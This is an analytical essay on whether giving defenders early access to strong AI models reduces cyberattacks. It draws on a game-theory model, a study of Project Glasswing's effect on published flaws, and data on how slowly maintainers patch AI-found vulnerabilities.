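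*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds a hacker who can search for flaws or learn about them from updates. If searching is hard, an update can reveal a flaw the hacker might never have found. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy for the hacker.

AI makes it easier to search for flaws. This strengthens the case for releasing fixes, but also means that secrecy protects users less while they wait for them. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues, in OODA Loop's *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, that the tools of attackers, defenders and researchers have improved at roughly the same speed. If so, keeping a flaw secret no longer gives defenders much of a head start. A lab might still give them one by keeping its best model from attackers.

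### Three players and a race

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with a Stackelberg game, in which an AI lab moves first and a defender and an attacker respond. The lab chooses how many weeks to keep its new model from the attacker. The defender gets the model immediately, while the attacker has to use the previous one until those weeks are over. The lab can also choose zero weeks, so that both get the new model at the same time, or withhold it from both.

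The defender and the attacker then race over one, two or three flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each round lasts a week, in which each side can attempt one step on one flaw. Shipping always succeeds, but the chance of success at any other step depends on the AI model. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, either side has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw in a week of trying. A side that fails can try again the next week.

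After a patch ships, the share of systems that have it, which the paper calls coverage, grows by about 11 percentage points a week and reaches 100% after nine weeks. This rate stays the same however good the AI models become. An attacker with a working exploit can strike every week and does damage in proportion to the share of systems still unpatched. One week of attacks when no systems are patched counts as one unit of harm.

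The lab wants to limit that harm but loses money while it holds the model back:

*lab's payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks of delay)*

The defender's welfare is minus the sum of the harm it suffers and a small penalty for each action it takes. A real lab may care less about harm to other people than this formula assumes. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab weighing its own interests may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

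### A worked example

A step that succeeds with probability *p* in each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. Suppose that shipping takes one round and every other step has a success rate of 0.5. The defender then needs 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 rounds on average to ship a patch, and the attacker needs 2 + 2 = 4 on average to have an exploit ready. The table treats these averages as exact and uses the paper's nine-week adoption period to add up the harm from one flaw.

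| Success rate per step | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after | Attacker's lead | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both sides | 4 rounds | 7 rounds | 3 rounds | 7 units |
| 1 for both sides | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 2 rounds | 6 units |
| 1 for the defender, 0.5 for the attacker | 4 rounds | 4 rounds | None | 4 units |

In the first case, the attacker strikes for three rounds before the patch ships and does 3 units of harm. Users then install the patch over nine weeks, during which the attacker does another 4 units. The harm during installation is the same in every row.

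When both sides improve equally, the attacker becomes twice as fast and the defender only 1.75 times as fast, but the attacker's lead shrinks from 3 rounds to 2 and total harm falls from 7 units to 6. Harm falls because it depends on how long the attacker can strike before users have the patch, not on each side's proportional speed-up. Improving only the defender's tools cuts harm much more, to 4 units.

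### Capability gap and capability level

*The Oracle's Gambit* mainly argues that defenders benefit from having a better model than the attacker, not from a better model that both sides share. In the paper's main comparison, both sides upgrade from OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, to Mythos Preview. The frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the attacker has to stay one model behind, with Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

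Landolt and colleagues compare the shared improvement to a Red Queen's race, in which both sides run faster and neither gets ahead. They attribute this to the defender's extra steps, which make the defender's overall speed-up smaller than the attacker's when both make equal gains. But the extra steps are not enough to explain the result, because the defender in the worked example also has them and still benefits from equal progress.

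In the paper's calculation, attackers gain more than defenders from the same model. The estimated chance of writing an exploit in a week rises from 4% with GPT-4o to 26% with Mythos Preview, a factor of 6.5. The chance of writing a patch rises by a factor of 3.4, and the chance of testing one by a factor of about 3. On average, an attacker with GPT-4o needs 39 weeks to have an exploit ready, and a defender with the same model needs 35 to ship a patch. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7 weeks and the defender 10. The defender falls behind because the estimated gains are larger for attackers, and the number of steps each side must complete has little to do with it.

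The paper also stops counting harm after 48 weeks. An attacker who needs 39 weeks to prepare has little time left to strike before the count ends, so slow attackers look less dangerous than they are. If the race over a single flaw instead runs until the patch ships, the paper's own success rates imply that users face a working exploit for about 10 weeks on average when both sides have GPT-4o, and about 4 weeks when both have Mythos Preview. The GPT-4o average is high, even though the defender is usually faster, because slow races vary widely and the defender loses some of them by many months. The weeks after the patch ships add at most 4 units of harm in either case. Over a long enough period, a better shared model therefore helps the defender in this race, even with success rates that favour attack.

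A 48-week limit is reasonable for studying one model release, since newer models will arrive within the year, but it can reverse the result of a comparison. If the worked example stopped after six rounds, equal progress would appear to raise harm from 2 units to 3.7, because a fast attacker would have done much of its damage by then, while a slow one would have barely begun.

### When shared progress helps attackers

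An older model gives a better reason to fear shared progress. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used published data on how quickly software makers write patches, users install them and attackers write exploits. For flaws that become public before a patch exists, they calculated that the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Software makers wrote most patches quickly, so AI that wrote them instantly would save little time, while AI that wrote exploits instantly would remove one of the attackers' main delays. If AI did both, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than in 2022, according to CSET's summary of the work.

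Shared progress therefore helps whichever side it saves more time. In the worked example, AI saves the defender three rounds and the attacker two, so the defender benefits. In Lohn and Jackson's data, the defender's longest delay is installation, which faster patch-writing does not shorten. They found that if users installed patches five times faster, it would do more good than if patches could be written instantly.

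*The Oracle's Gambit* probably underestimates how long defenders take to install patches. It treats 63 days, an industry figure for the average time to repair a flaw, as the time by which every system has the patch. If coverage grew steadily and the average system waited 63 days, the last would wait 126. In the worked example, that would raise total harm to 10.5 units when both sides have the better model and 8.5 when only the defender has it. The head start would still prevent 2 units of harm, but the remaining harm would double. Even 126 days may be optimistic, since some systems never get the patch.

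### Whether flaws can run out

The capability level could also matter because defenders might eventually find most of the flaws. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models a program with a fixed number of flaws, which attackers and defenders search for independently. An attacker gains a zero-day only by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. In this model, equal progress by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days. The expected number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if both find all ten.

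A head start helps the defender in this model too. If the defender has found eight flaws by the time the attacker has found five, the attacker is left with only one zero-day. The gap between the two sides and the level they have reached both matter. *The Oracle's Gambit* does not capture the effect of the level because its two sides compete over at most three given flaws, with no wider stock to use up.

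Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that every flaw a defender finds stops being useful to attackers. Lohn and Jackson doubt that the supply of flaws will run out soon. In the data they used, human bug hunters kept finding new flaws in the same software, though more slowly over time. AI that searches more creatively could keep finding them for years. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a LessWrong post, predicts that AI will favour defenders in the long run but leave people badly exposed for a while because patches reach them slowly.

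A lab also cannot keep creating new gaps between defenders and attackers forever. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that when models approach the best possible performance at a task, a newer model offers little or no advantage. In the worked example, once both sides succeed at every step, a better model cannot put the defender ahead. Whether defenders can then protect themselves depends on the capability itself and on how fast users install patches.

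### The case for early release, and where its numbers come from

Landolt and colleagues applied their game to four upgrades from one model to the next, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview. For each upgrade, they drew 150 sets of success rates at random from the range of their estimates and calculated the lab's best choice. Early release to the defender was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws. The share was highest for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which gave attackers the largest gain. The typical best head start ranged from 11 to 25 weeks, and early release cut the frequency of attacks by 14% to 41% compared with releasing to everyone at once.

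Part of this result is built into the game. An attacker with a better model could always choose not to use it, so taking it away never helps the attacker, and a longer window never harms the defender. Only the penalty for delay gives the lab a reason to release the model more widely. The paper sets that penalty at 0.05 per week, one-twentieth of the harm from a week of attacks on unpatched systems. Public data don't show how large the penalty should be, so the paper uses a value from the range in which the best window for a made-up pair of models was neither zero nor as long as possible. For Mythos Preview, early release remained the best choice at every penalty tested, but the best length for the window changed.

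The ideal length of a head start also depends on the number of flaws. For Mythos Preview it is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two, because each side in the game can work on only one flaw at a time. Real defenders face thousands of flaws and have many people and copies of a model to work on them. Anthropic began selling a filtered version of a Mythos-class model nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing. The game cannot be used to judge whether that was too soon, and it cannot represent a public model with misuse filters.

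Nobody has measured how often an AI model completes each of these steps in a week. Landolt and colleagues got their estimates by having the language model GPT-5.1 simulate five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts based their estimates on benchmark results and on the reports that developers publish about their models. The method comes from *Scalable Delphi* by Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who also co-wrote *The Oracle's Gambit*. It imitates a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and revise their answers.

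The method has done well on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked simulated panels to predict it from the other agents' scores. For two leading models, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. But the panels knew how similar agents had scored on the same test. No comparable record exists of how often AI fixes a real flaw within a week, so the benchmark results only weakly support the estimates used in the game.

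The 80% to 95% figure also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The random draws reflect how far the simulated experts disagreed, and Lorenz and Fritz warn that such disagreement only partly tracks how uncertain an estimate is. In one of their tests, experts played by the same language model differed by 0.5 percentage points after discussion, while the same expert played by different models differed by 4.4. GPT-5.1 played every expert in *The Oracle's Gambit*, so the draws cannot include disagreement between models. The draws also vary each success rate separately, so it is unlikely that any of them represents a panel that was wrong about all the defensive skills at once.

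The game's one-week rounds are another distortion. Even with perfect tools, the defender needs four weeks for its four steps and the attacker needs two. Yet the Linux kernel's developers had patches for Copy Fail under review within two days. A game with one-day rounds might show that a good model helps defenders much more, provided users could also install patches faster.

### What each side knows, and who is defending

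Both sides in the game have full observability, so each can see exactly how far the other has got with every flaw. The defender can therefore work first on the flaw that the attacker is closest to exploiting. It can also delay a patch when shipping it would reveal too much. Landolt and colleagues consider this assumption cautious because it makes the defender stronger than real defenders are, which leaves less for a head start to achieve. That may be right overall, but a defender who can see which flaws are urgent can also make better use of a head start than one who has to guess.

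Other assumptions understate the defender's strengths. The game gives both sides the same chance of finding a flaw if they have the same AI model. Lohn points out that a defender can openly scan a gigabyte of its own software, while an attacker who has broken into a network would risk detection by scanning that much there or sending it elsewhere. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, which attackers can download and scan on their own computers.

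The game probably underestimates how much a patch helps attackers. Its estimated rate for Mythos Preview implies that turning a patch into an exploit takes more than three weeks on average. AI can do it in half an hour, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, and Project Zero now plans as if it took no time. If it does take no time, the attacker gets an exploit as soon as the defender ships a patch, and harm in the worked example can never fall below 4 units. Once the defender can ship a patch as soon as the attacker is ready, a longer head start doesn't reduce harm further unless users also install patches faster.

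In the game, a single defender finds flaws and writes, tests and ships the patches, and early access speeds up all of this work. In reality, one company may find a flaw, but a volunteer has to write the fix and a hospital has to install it. If only the company has the new AI model, the other two work no faster. Averages across all defenders also hide those who lag behind, such as hospitals and utilities.

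With many defenders, finding flaws faster could even cause harm. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated 260 connected systems, each with limited capacity for repairs. When AI found flaws faster than staff could fix them, the backlog grew and break-ins spread more widely. The simulation did not use data from a real network, and it counted only known flaws towards the risk of attack, even though a flaw that a defender has found and kept secret is no easier to exploit than before. A backlog becomes more dangerous if its contents leak or if attackers can find the same flaws themselves, which is easier once they have a similar model.

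*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that the attacker stays exactly one model behind until the early-access window closes, and that nobody steals the new model or publishes an equally good one. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs for future work. If a rival released an equal model in week 9 of a 24-week window, the defender would lose its advantage. Unless the lab ended the window early, it would bear another 15 weeks of delay that protected nobody.

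## Did early access reduce attacks? Evidence from Project Glasswing

Landolt and colleagues' game predicts fewer attacks when defenders get a model first. Project Glasswing offers a test of this, because some firms got Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and others could not. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used this difference to measure the effects of access over its first six months. The firms with access published far more flaws, many of them serious, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the extra flaws or that they attacked these firms' products less often.

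### How the study isolates the effect of access

Most published flaws receive an identifier in CVE, an international list that records the date, the product and often the finder. Mosk used this list and a Chinese national database to count the flaws in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. The 13 firms with access were Anthropic, its 11 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

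Mosk's main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, because Anthropic's terms barred all of them from its models throughout. Adding nine Russian firms made no difference, since they had only ten published flaws between them. Mosk also used a group of 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. That comparison stops in May because some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

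Mosk compared the change in published flaws at the Glasswing firms after the launch with the change at the Chinese firms. This helps separate the effect of Mythos Preview from other changes over the same period, such as better public AI tools. It also accounts for existing differences between firms, since Microsoft publishes more flaws than a router maker in any month. The average Glasswing firm had 29 published flaws a month before the launch and 116 after it. The Chinese firms together went from 157 to 193, a rise of 23%. If the Glasswing average would also have risen by 23% without Mythos, it would have reached about 36 a month, and the rest of the increase is the effect of access.

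Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme. The groups can publish different numbers of flaws and follow different rules, as long as nothing except access changed their relative growth. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Glasswing, but Mosk checked earlier data. The groups' growth did not differ significantly before March 2026, by which time the launch partners were already using the model. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the method showed no effect, as it should.

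### More flaws, and more serious ones

Mosk's main estimate comes from an equation that, in words, is:

*log(1 + flaws published) = firm's usual level + general level that month + effect of access + chance variation*

The estimated effect is 0.784 on a log scale, which is a rise of about 120%, or 36 extra flaws a month for the average firm. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only 13 firms, and a test designed for small groups gives a range from about 40% to 240%.

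The effect looks larger in the simple averages because Google and Microsoft dominate them, whereas the logarithm gives each firm's proportional growth equal weight. Google averaged 70 flaws a month before the launch and 671 from June to September, while the Linux Foundation's average hardly changed. When firms with many flaws are given more weight, the estimated rise is about 210%.

High-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. AI is best at finding memory errors, because a program that uses the wrong part of its memory often crashes, which confirms the error. But flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, also doubled.

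The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports. A firm reserves an identifier once it has accepted or confirmed a flaw, and the median wait from then until publication fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change.

The best evidence that Mythos itself helped is that the firms' own security teams were credited with finding 32 flaws a month per firm, up from about 4. But this accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Individual researchers outside the firms, who had no access to Mythos, went from 11 to 33. Something else therefore also helped people find more flaws in these firms' products, probably the public AI tools that improved over the same months.

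Mosk measured repair speed using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' reports of flaws to software makers. Relative to other makers, Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams did not have the model, still shipped a typical fix within one day of publication.

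Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed and published. The 13 firms published about 9,000 flaws in the six months after the launch, while Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Mosk's results could therefore miss a large backlog of unfixed flaws.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

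Large software makers use bug bounties to pay outside researchers for finding flaws. Once a maker's own team has a better model, an outside researcher searching the same code is more likely to find a flaw the team has already found, and earn nothing. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited in 2024 with finding at least one flaw, and compared those who had worked on the Glasswing firms' code with those who had not.

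After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected from a comparison with researchers who had not worked on it. The first group also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, so they seem to have switched to other firms' code rather than stopped looking for flaws. Mosk suggests that this spreads some of the benefit of Mythos to firms without it, because skilled people now spend more time on their code.

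The benefit is probably small. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code, the fall amounts to about one fewer flaw reported in that code every two years. Some of the fall may have happened anyway, because these researchers' reports on that code were already falling slowly in 2025.

The Glasswing firms did not run short of outside help either, as outside reports about their products tripled. Most of the increase came from people who had received no credit in 2024, while established specialists contributed less.

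### Why a smaller share of flaws came under attack

Mosk counted a flaw as exploited within a month if public evidence of an attack appeared no later than 30 days after the flaw was published. The evidence came from catalogues kept by CISA and the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms.

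A share can fall simply because the total grows, so this may not be the large drop in attacks it appears to be. The table gives an example with made-up numbers for a group of firms.

| | Flaws published | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| After, if attackers ignore all the extra flaws | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |
| After, if defenders also fix 2 of the 6 before attackers find them | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

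In the middle row, the share halves although attackers exploit as many flaws as before. Only the last row shows early access preventing attacks. The number of exploited flaws distinguishes these cases, and Mosk found no change in it relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, while the total number of flaws they published rose by at least two-thirds.

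The count is too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. It covers only flaws published up to May, which includes just two months after the launch. By the usual 95% standard, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about 40%. Even the drop in the share is not statistically significant in every comparison. It falls short against Chinese firms over three months and against the large non-Chinese firms over one month. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

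Zero-days, flaws that attackers are already exploiting when they are published, offer a more direct test. If defenders with Mythos find flaws before attackers do, attackers should have fewer zero-days to use. The number of zero-days in Glasswing firms' products, about four a month, did not change significantly. Zero-days did fall as a share of these firms' flaws, by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones, but this could happen without any prevention. Firms often learn of a zero-day because someone notices an attack, whereas they find other flaws by scanning code, so more scanning lowers the share by adding flaws that are unlikely to be zero-days.

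According to the summary of Mosk's paper, AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". Defenders did fix these flaws first, but fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and used it. The data do not show that attackers would have done so within these six months.

The benefit may come later. Before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Removing hidden flaws should also matter most once attackers have models similar to the defenders', and six months of attack data cannot test that.

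Mosk's other measures suggest that the extra flaws were usable. A standard forecasting system rated them about as likely as earlier flaws to be exploited within 30 days. The number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the rise in published flaws in the comparison with non-Chinese firms. One explanation is that attackers have limited time and already had enough flaws to choose from. If so, attacks could rise once AI makes them easier to carry out, even if no new flaws appear.

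### How the estimate depends on the comparison

There is much stronger evidence that published flaws increased than that attacks changed, but the size of the increase depends on the comparison used. The table shows Mosk's estimates converted to percentages.

| Comparison | Rise in published flaws due to access |
|---|---|
| All Chinese firms | 120% |
| The 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% |
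| All Chinese firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own long-run trend | About 100% |
| All Chinese firms, allowing for a separate change from February 2026 | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | About 40% |

**Selection.** Anthropic chose makers of widely used software as its partners. These firms had large security teams and may have been about to search their code harder anyway. The two groups' similar growth before March 2026 makes a gradual difference between them less likely, but it cannot rule out a change that began when access did. For example, a firm that joins a well-publicised security programme may assign more people to look for flaws, whichever model they use.

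The choice of partners also limits what the results show about other defenders. JPMorganChase had no published flaws because the list covers software that firms supply to others. The study therefore misses any repairs the bank made to its own systems, and it would also miss such repairs at a hospital or a water company.

**Chinese disclosure rules.** Since 2021, China has required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricted what anyone can share with foreign organisations. Unchanged rules would not distort the comparison, but if China had tightened them in April, Chinese firms would have published less and the effect of Mythos would look too large. Mosk found no sign of tightening. After the launch, Chinese makers issued identifiers for 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46. The share published through independent bodies, which do not need the maker's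 cooperation, barely changed. No public data can show whether officials kept other flaws secret.

A less deliberate problem is that VulDB, one of those independent bodies, issued 172 identifiers for flaws in Chinese products in April but only 18 in July, before its count recovered. The drop would have made the Glasswing firms' growth look faster by comparison for a few months.

**Other AI tools.** Chinese firms had no access to any of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to the public from February, could explain part of the difference. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, the estimated effect of Mythos fell to about 63%. That figure may be too low, because the February change also includes the effect of the partners' early use of Mythos in March. Chinese firms could not use OpenAI's models either, and none of Mosk's estimates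 separates the effect of Mythos from that of OpenAI's cybersecurity models, which some defenders could use from the spring.

The large non-Chinese firms are a better comparison group for measuring what Mythos added, since they could buy the same public models as Glasswing's members. But the 40% estimate is only weakly significant. It also covers just the first two months of access, when the effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. Access to Mythos alone probably raised the number of published flaws by around half in its early months. The 120% figure is better read as the combined effect of Mythos and other advantages that the selected American firms had over Chinese ones.

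Attacks on Chinese firms are also hard to use as a comparison because public evidence of them appears later. When attackers exploit a flaw in a Chinese product, the first public evidence appears a median of 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. Mosk's three-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products. Only eight Chinese flaws in the window counted as exploited, too few to compare trends reliably.

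### What independent counts add

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large software makers and open-source projects. The list includes some Glasswing members, as well as other firms such as Oracle, Samsung and Intel. Epoch AI (2026) found about 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. These counts can change as organisations revise their severity ratings. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), published in early July, gave the earlier record as about 440.

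Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 5,649 published flaws in April and 17,223 in November, across all severities and organisations. April's total was only slightly above the previous December's, and most of the growth came from June onwards. These figures confirm the surge, which spread far beyond the selected defenders. Without a comparison group, however, the figures cannot show what caused it. Epoch AI notes that more people may have been looking for flaws.

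By then Anthropic had expanded Glasswing, and the public could soon buy newer models with strong hacking skills. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, averaged 28 published flaws a month before the launch and 719 a month from June to September, according to Mosk's data. Oracle may have been among the unnamed organisations that joined Glasswing in June. Early access probably brought some discoveries forward, but the later figures suggest that many software makers would have found more flaws in 2026 without it.

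VulnCheck's records support Mosk's finding that attacks did not keep pace with publication. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, similar to the comparable figures for 2024 and 2025. The number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number newly known to be exploited, whatever their age, rose by 10%. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, also describes a sharp rise in publication with little change in the number of flaws that attackers exploit or seem likely to exploit.

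Attackers do exploit some flaws found with AI, however. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. By November, attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That count leaves out most of what partners found in their own products, so the lower rate doesn't measure Glasswing as a whole. Many of the flaws were also recent, so attackers had had little time to exploit them.

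Google's figures are less reassuring. Its threat analysts counted 141 exploited flaws that became public between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google and VulnCheck use different sources and count different flaws, and Google's period covers two more months, so the results need not conflict. Neither count can show how many attacks would have happened without Glasswing.

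Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that are already public, rather than to new zero-days. Its analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches and published details because this is easier than finding flaws themselves. Mosk cannot determine whether access to Mythos helped against such attacks. The study includes only five Glasswing flaws from just after the launch that attackers first exploited within three months of publication. Mosk also has no data on when users installed the patches. A flaw that a Glasswing firm fixed in April may still have been open on a hospital's computers in September.

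## Can defenders repair flaws as fast as AI finds them?

Some companies with large security teams have repaired hundreds of flaws in their own software within weeks of an AI model finding them. The people who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers, have fallen far behind. Once a patch is written, organisations still have to install it, and many do so late or run software too old to receive patches. Anthropic's public count of the flaws its models find in open-source code is the most detailed record of where repairs stall.

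### From suspected flaw to patch

Anthropic's count starts with candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that no person has checked. To check a candidate, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainer. Anthropic also sends maintainers some unchecked findings, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and its Mythos Preview model had rated 6,202 candidate flaws as high or critical severity. People had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14% of those reported and 1.2% of all the candidates. Most of the candidates had not reached a maintainer. Nobody had yet checked 4,450 of them, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827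 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the usual 90 days allowed for a private fix. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some repairs. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

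The 90-day window explains much less now. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities. By 2 November, those reports were all more than five months old, but Anthropic knew of only 629 patches, including those for flaws it reported later. Even if all 629 fixed flaws reported by 22 May, almost 1,000 of those flaws would still have had no known patch. Anthropic has withdrawn some reports as duplicates and may have missed some patches, but duplicates and missed patches are unlikely to account for so many.

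### Which flaws to count

Around the start of September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined Anthropic's ledger, the itemised list behind these totals, and reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that it contained only 2,736 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings. Anthropic had marked 202 of the ledger's entries as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not yet fixed. Most of the rest were withdrawn or not yet reported.

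The repair rate depends heavily on whether it is measured against all findings or only those that maintainers have received. In this table, the September figures come from Garrity's analysis of the ledger and the others from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Known patches as a share of | 22 May | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 0.4% (97 of 23,019) | 0.8% (202 of 26,153) | 1.7% (629 of 37,966) |
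| Findings reported to maintainers | 6% (97 of 1,596) | 9% (202 of 2,298) | 12% (629 of 5,087) |

The share of all findings that have been fixed is a better measure of the danger to users, because a real flaw is open to attack whether or not anyone has reported it. Maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about, so the share of reported findings that have been fixed is a fairer measure of their work. That share is higher but still low.

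Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher figure of 421 patched flaws for September, which would double the patched share of all findings to 1.6%. Garrity suspects that Anthropic compiled the ledger partly with AI and did not review it enough. The ledger may also have been out of date, since Anthropic had updated it only in occasional batches. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) had reported a similar mismatch in June, with 27 fixed flaws in the ledger and 88 published advisories on the dashboard. Nobody has publicly reconciled the September numbers, but by either count, fewer than 2% of the findings had a known patch.

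The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled between May and November, from about 1,500 to 4,460, even though the share with a patch doubled. Over those months Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day.

Anthropic is also finding flaws faster than it can report them. Garrity calculated in June that at its early pace the company would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates. Anthropic has since added about 90 candidates a day and reported flaws slightly more slowly, so reporting the rest would now take more than four years. This estimate is rough because some candidates are false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company removed many duplicates from its November total, which makes recent reporting look slower than it was.

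Waiting is risky because other people are searching the same code. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. The delay did users no harm in those cases, but an attacker could find a confirmed flaw while it waits in the queue.

### How serious the flaws are

The backlog would matter less if most of the flaws were minor, and maintainers do rate them as less serious than Claude does. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, according to Garrity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

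The outside security firms agree with Claude's severity ratings much more often than maintainers do. In November, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 flaws and found that they matched exactly in 88% of cases. Claude rated 77% of these flaws as high or critical, and the firms rated 76% that way. Anthropic says maintainers' ratings differ because projects often have their own rules for severity, which Claude has no access to when it rates a flaw. A maintainer may know, for example, that no real program ever runs the faulty code.

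But the 88% figure probably overstates Claude's accuracy, because it covers only flaws in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting the most serious ones. By May, the firms had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for only 62.4%. The maintainers' figure has a similar weakness, since they usually rate severity only when they publish an advisory. Neither comparison covers the full backlog, but by either one, many serious flaws still need fixing.

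### What the reports cost a maintainer

Daniel Stenberg's data-transfer tool curl has an estimated 30 billion installations. In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned its code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities to Stenberg. The curl team spent hours reviewing them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, classifies three of the others as false positives and the fourth as an ordinary bug. The false positives concerned limitations that curl already documents.

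Garrity cites this case in questioning Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of checked findings are real. Five findings in one unusually well-tested program are little evidence either way, but a bigger batch followed in November. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which checks open-source projects that sign up, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was also wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

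Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something to fix, but only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the team had recently tightened. Anthropic's figure for real flaws can be much higher because it counts any flaw that a security firm confirms, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A firm might class a crash as a vulnerability even if it happens only with a combination of settings that nobody uses. The curl team would probably call it a bug, but it would have to read the report first.

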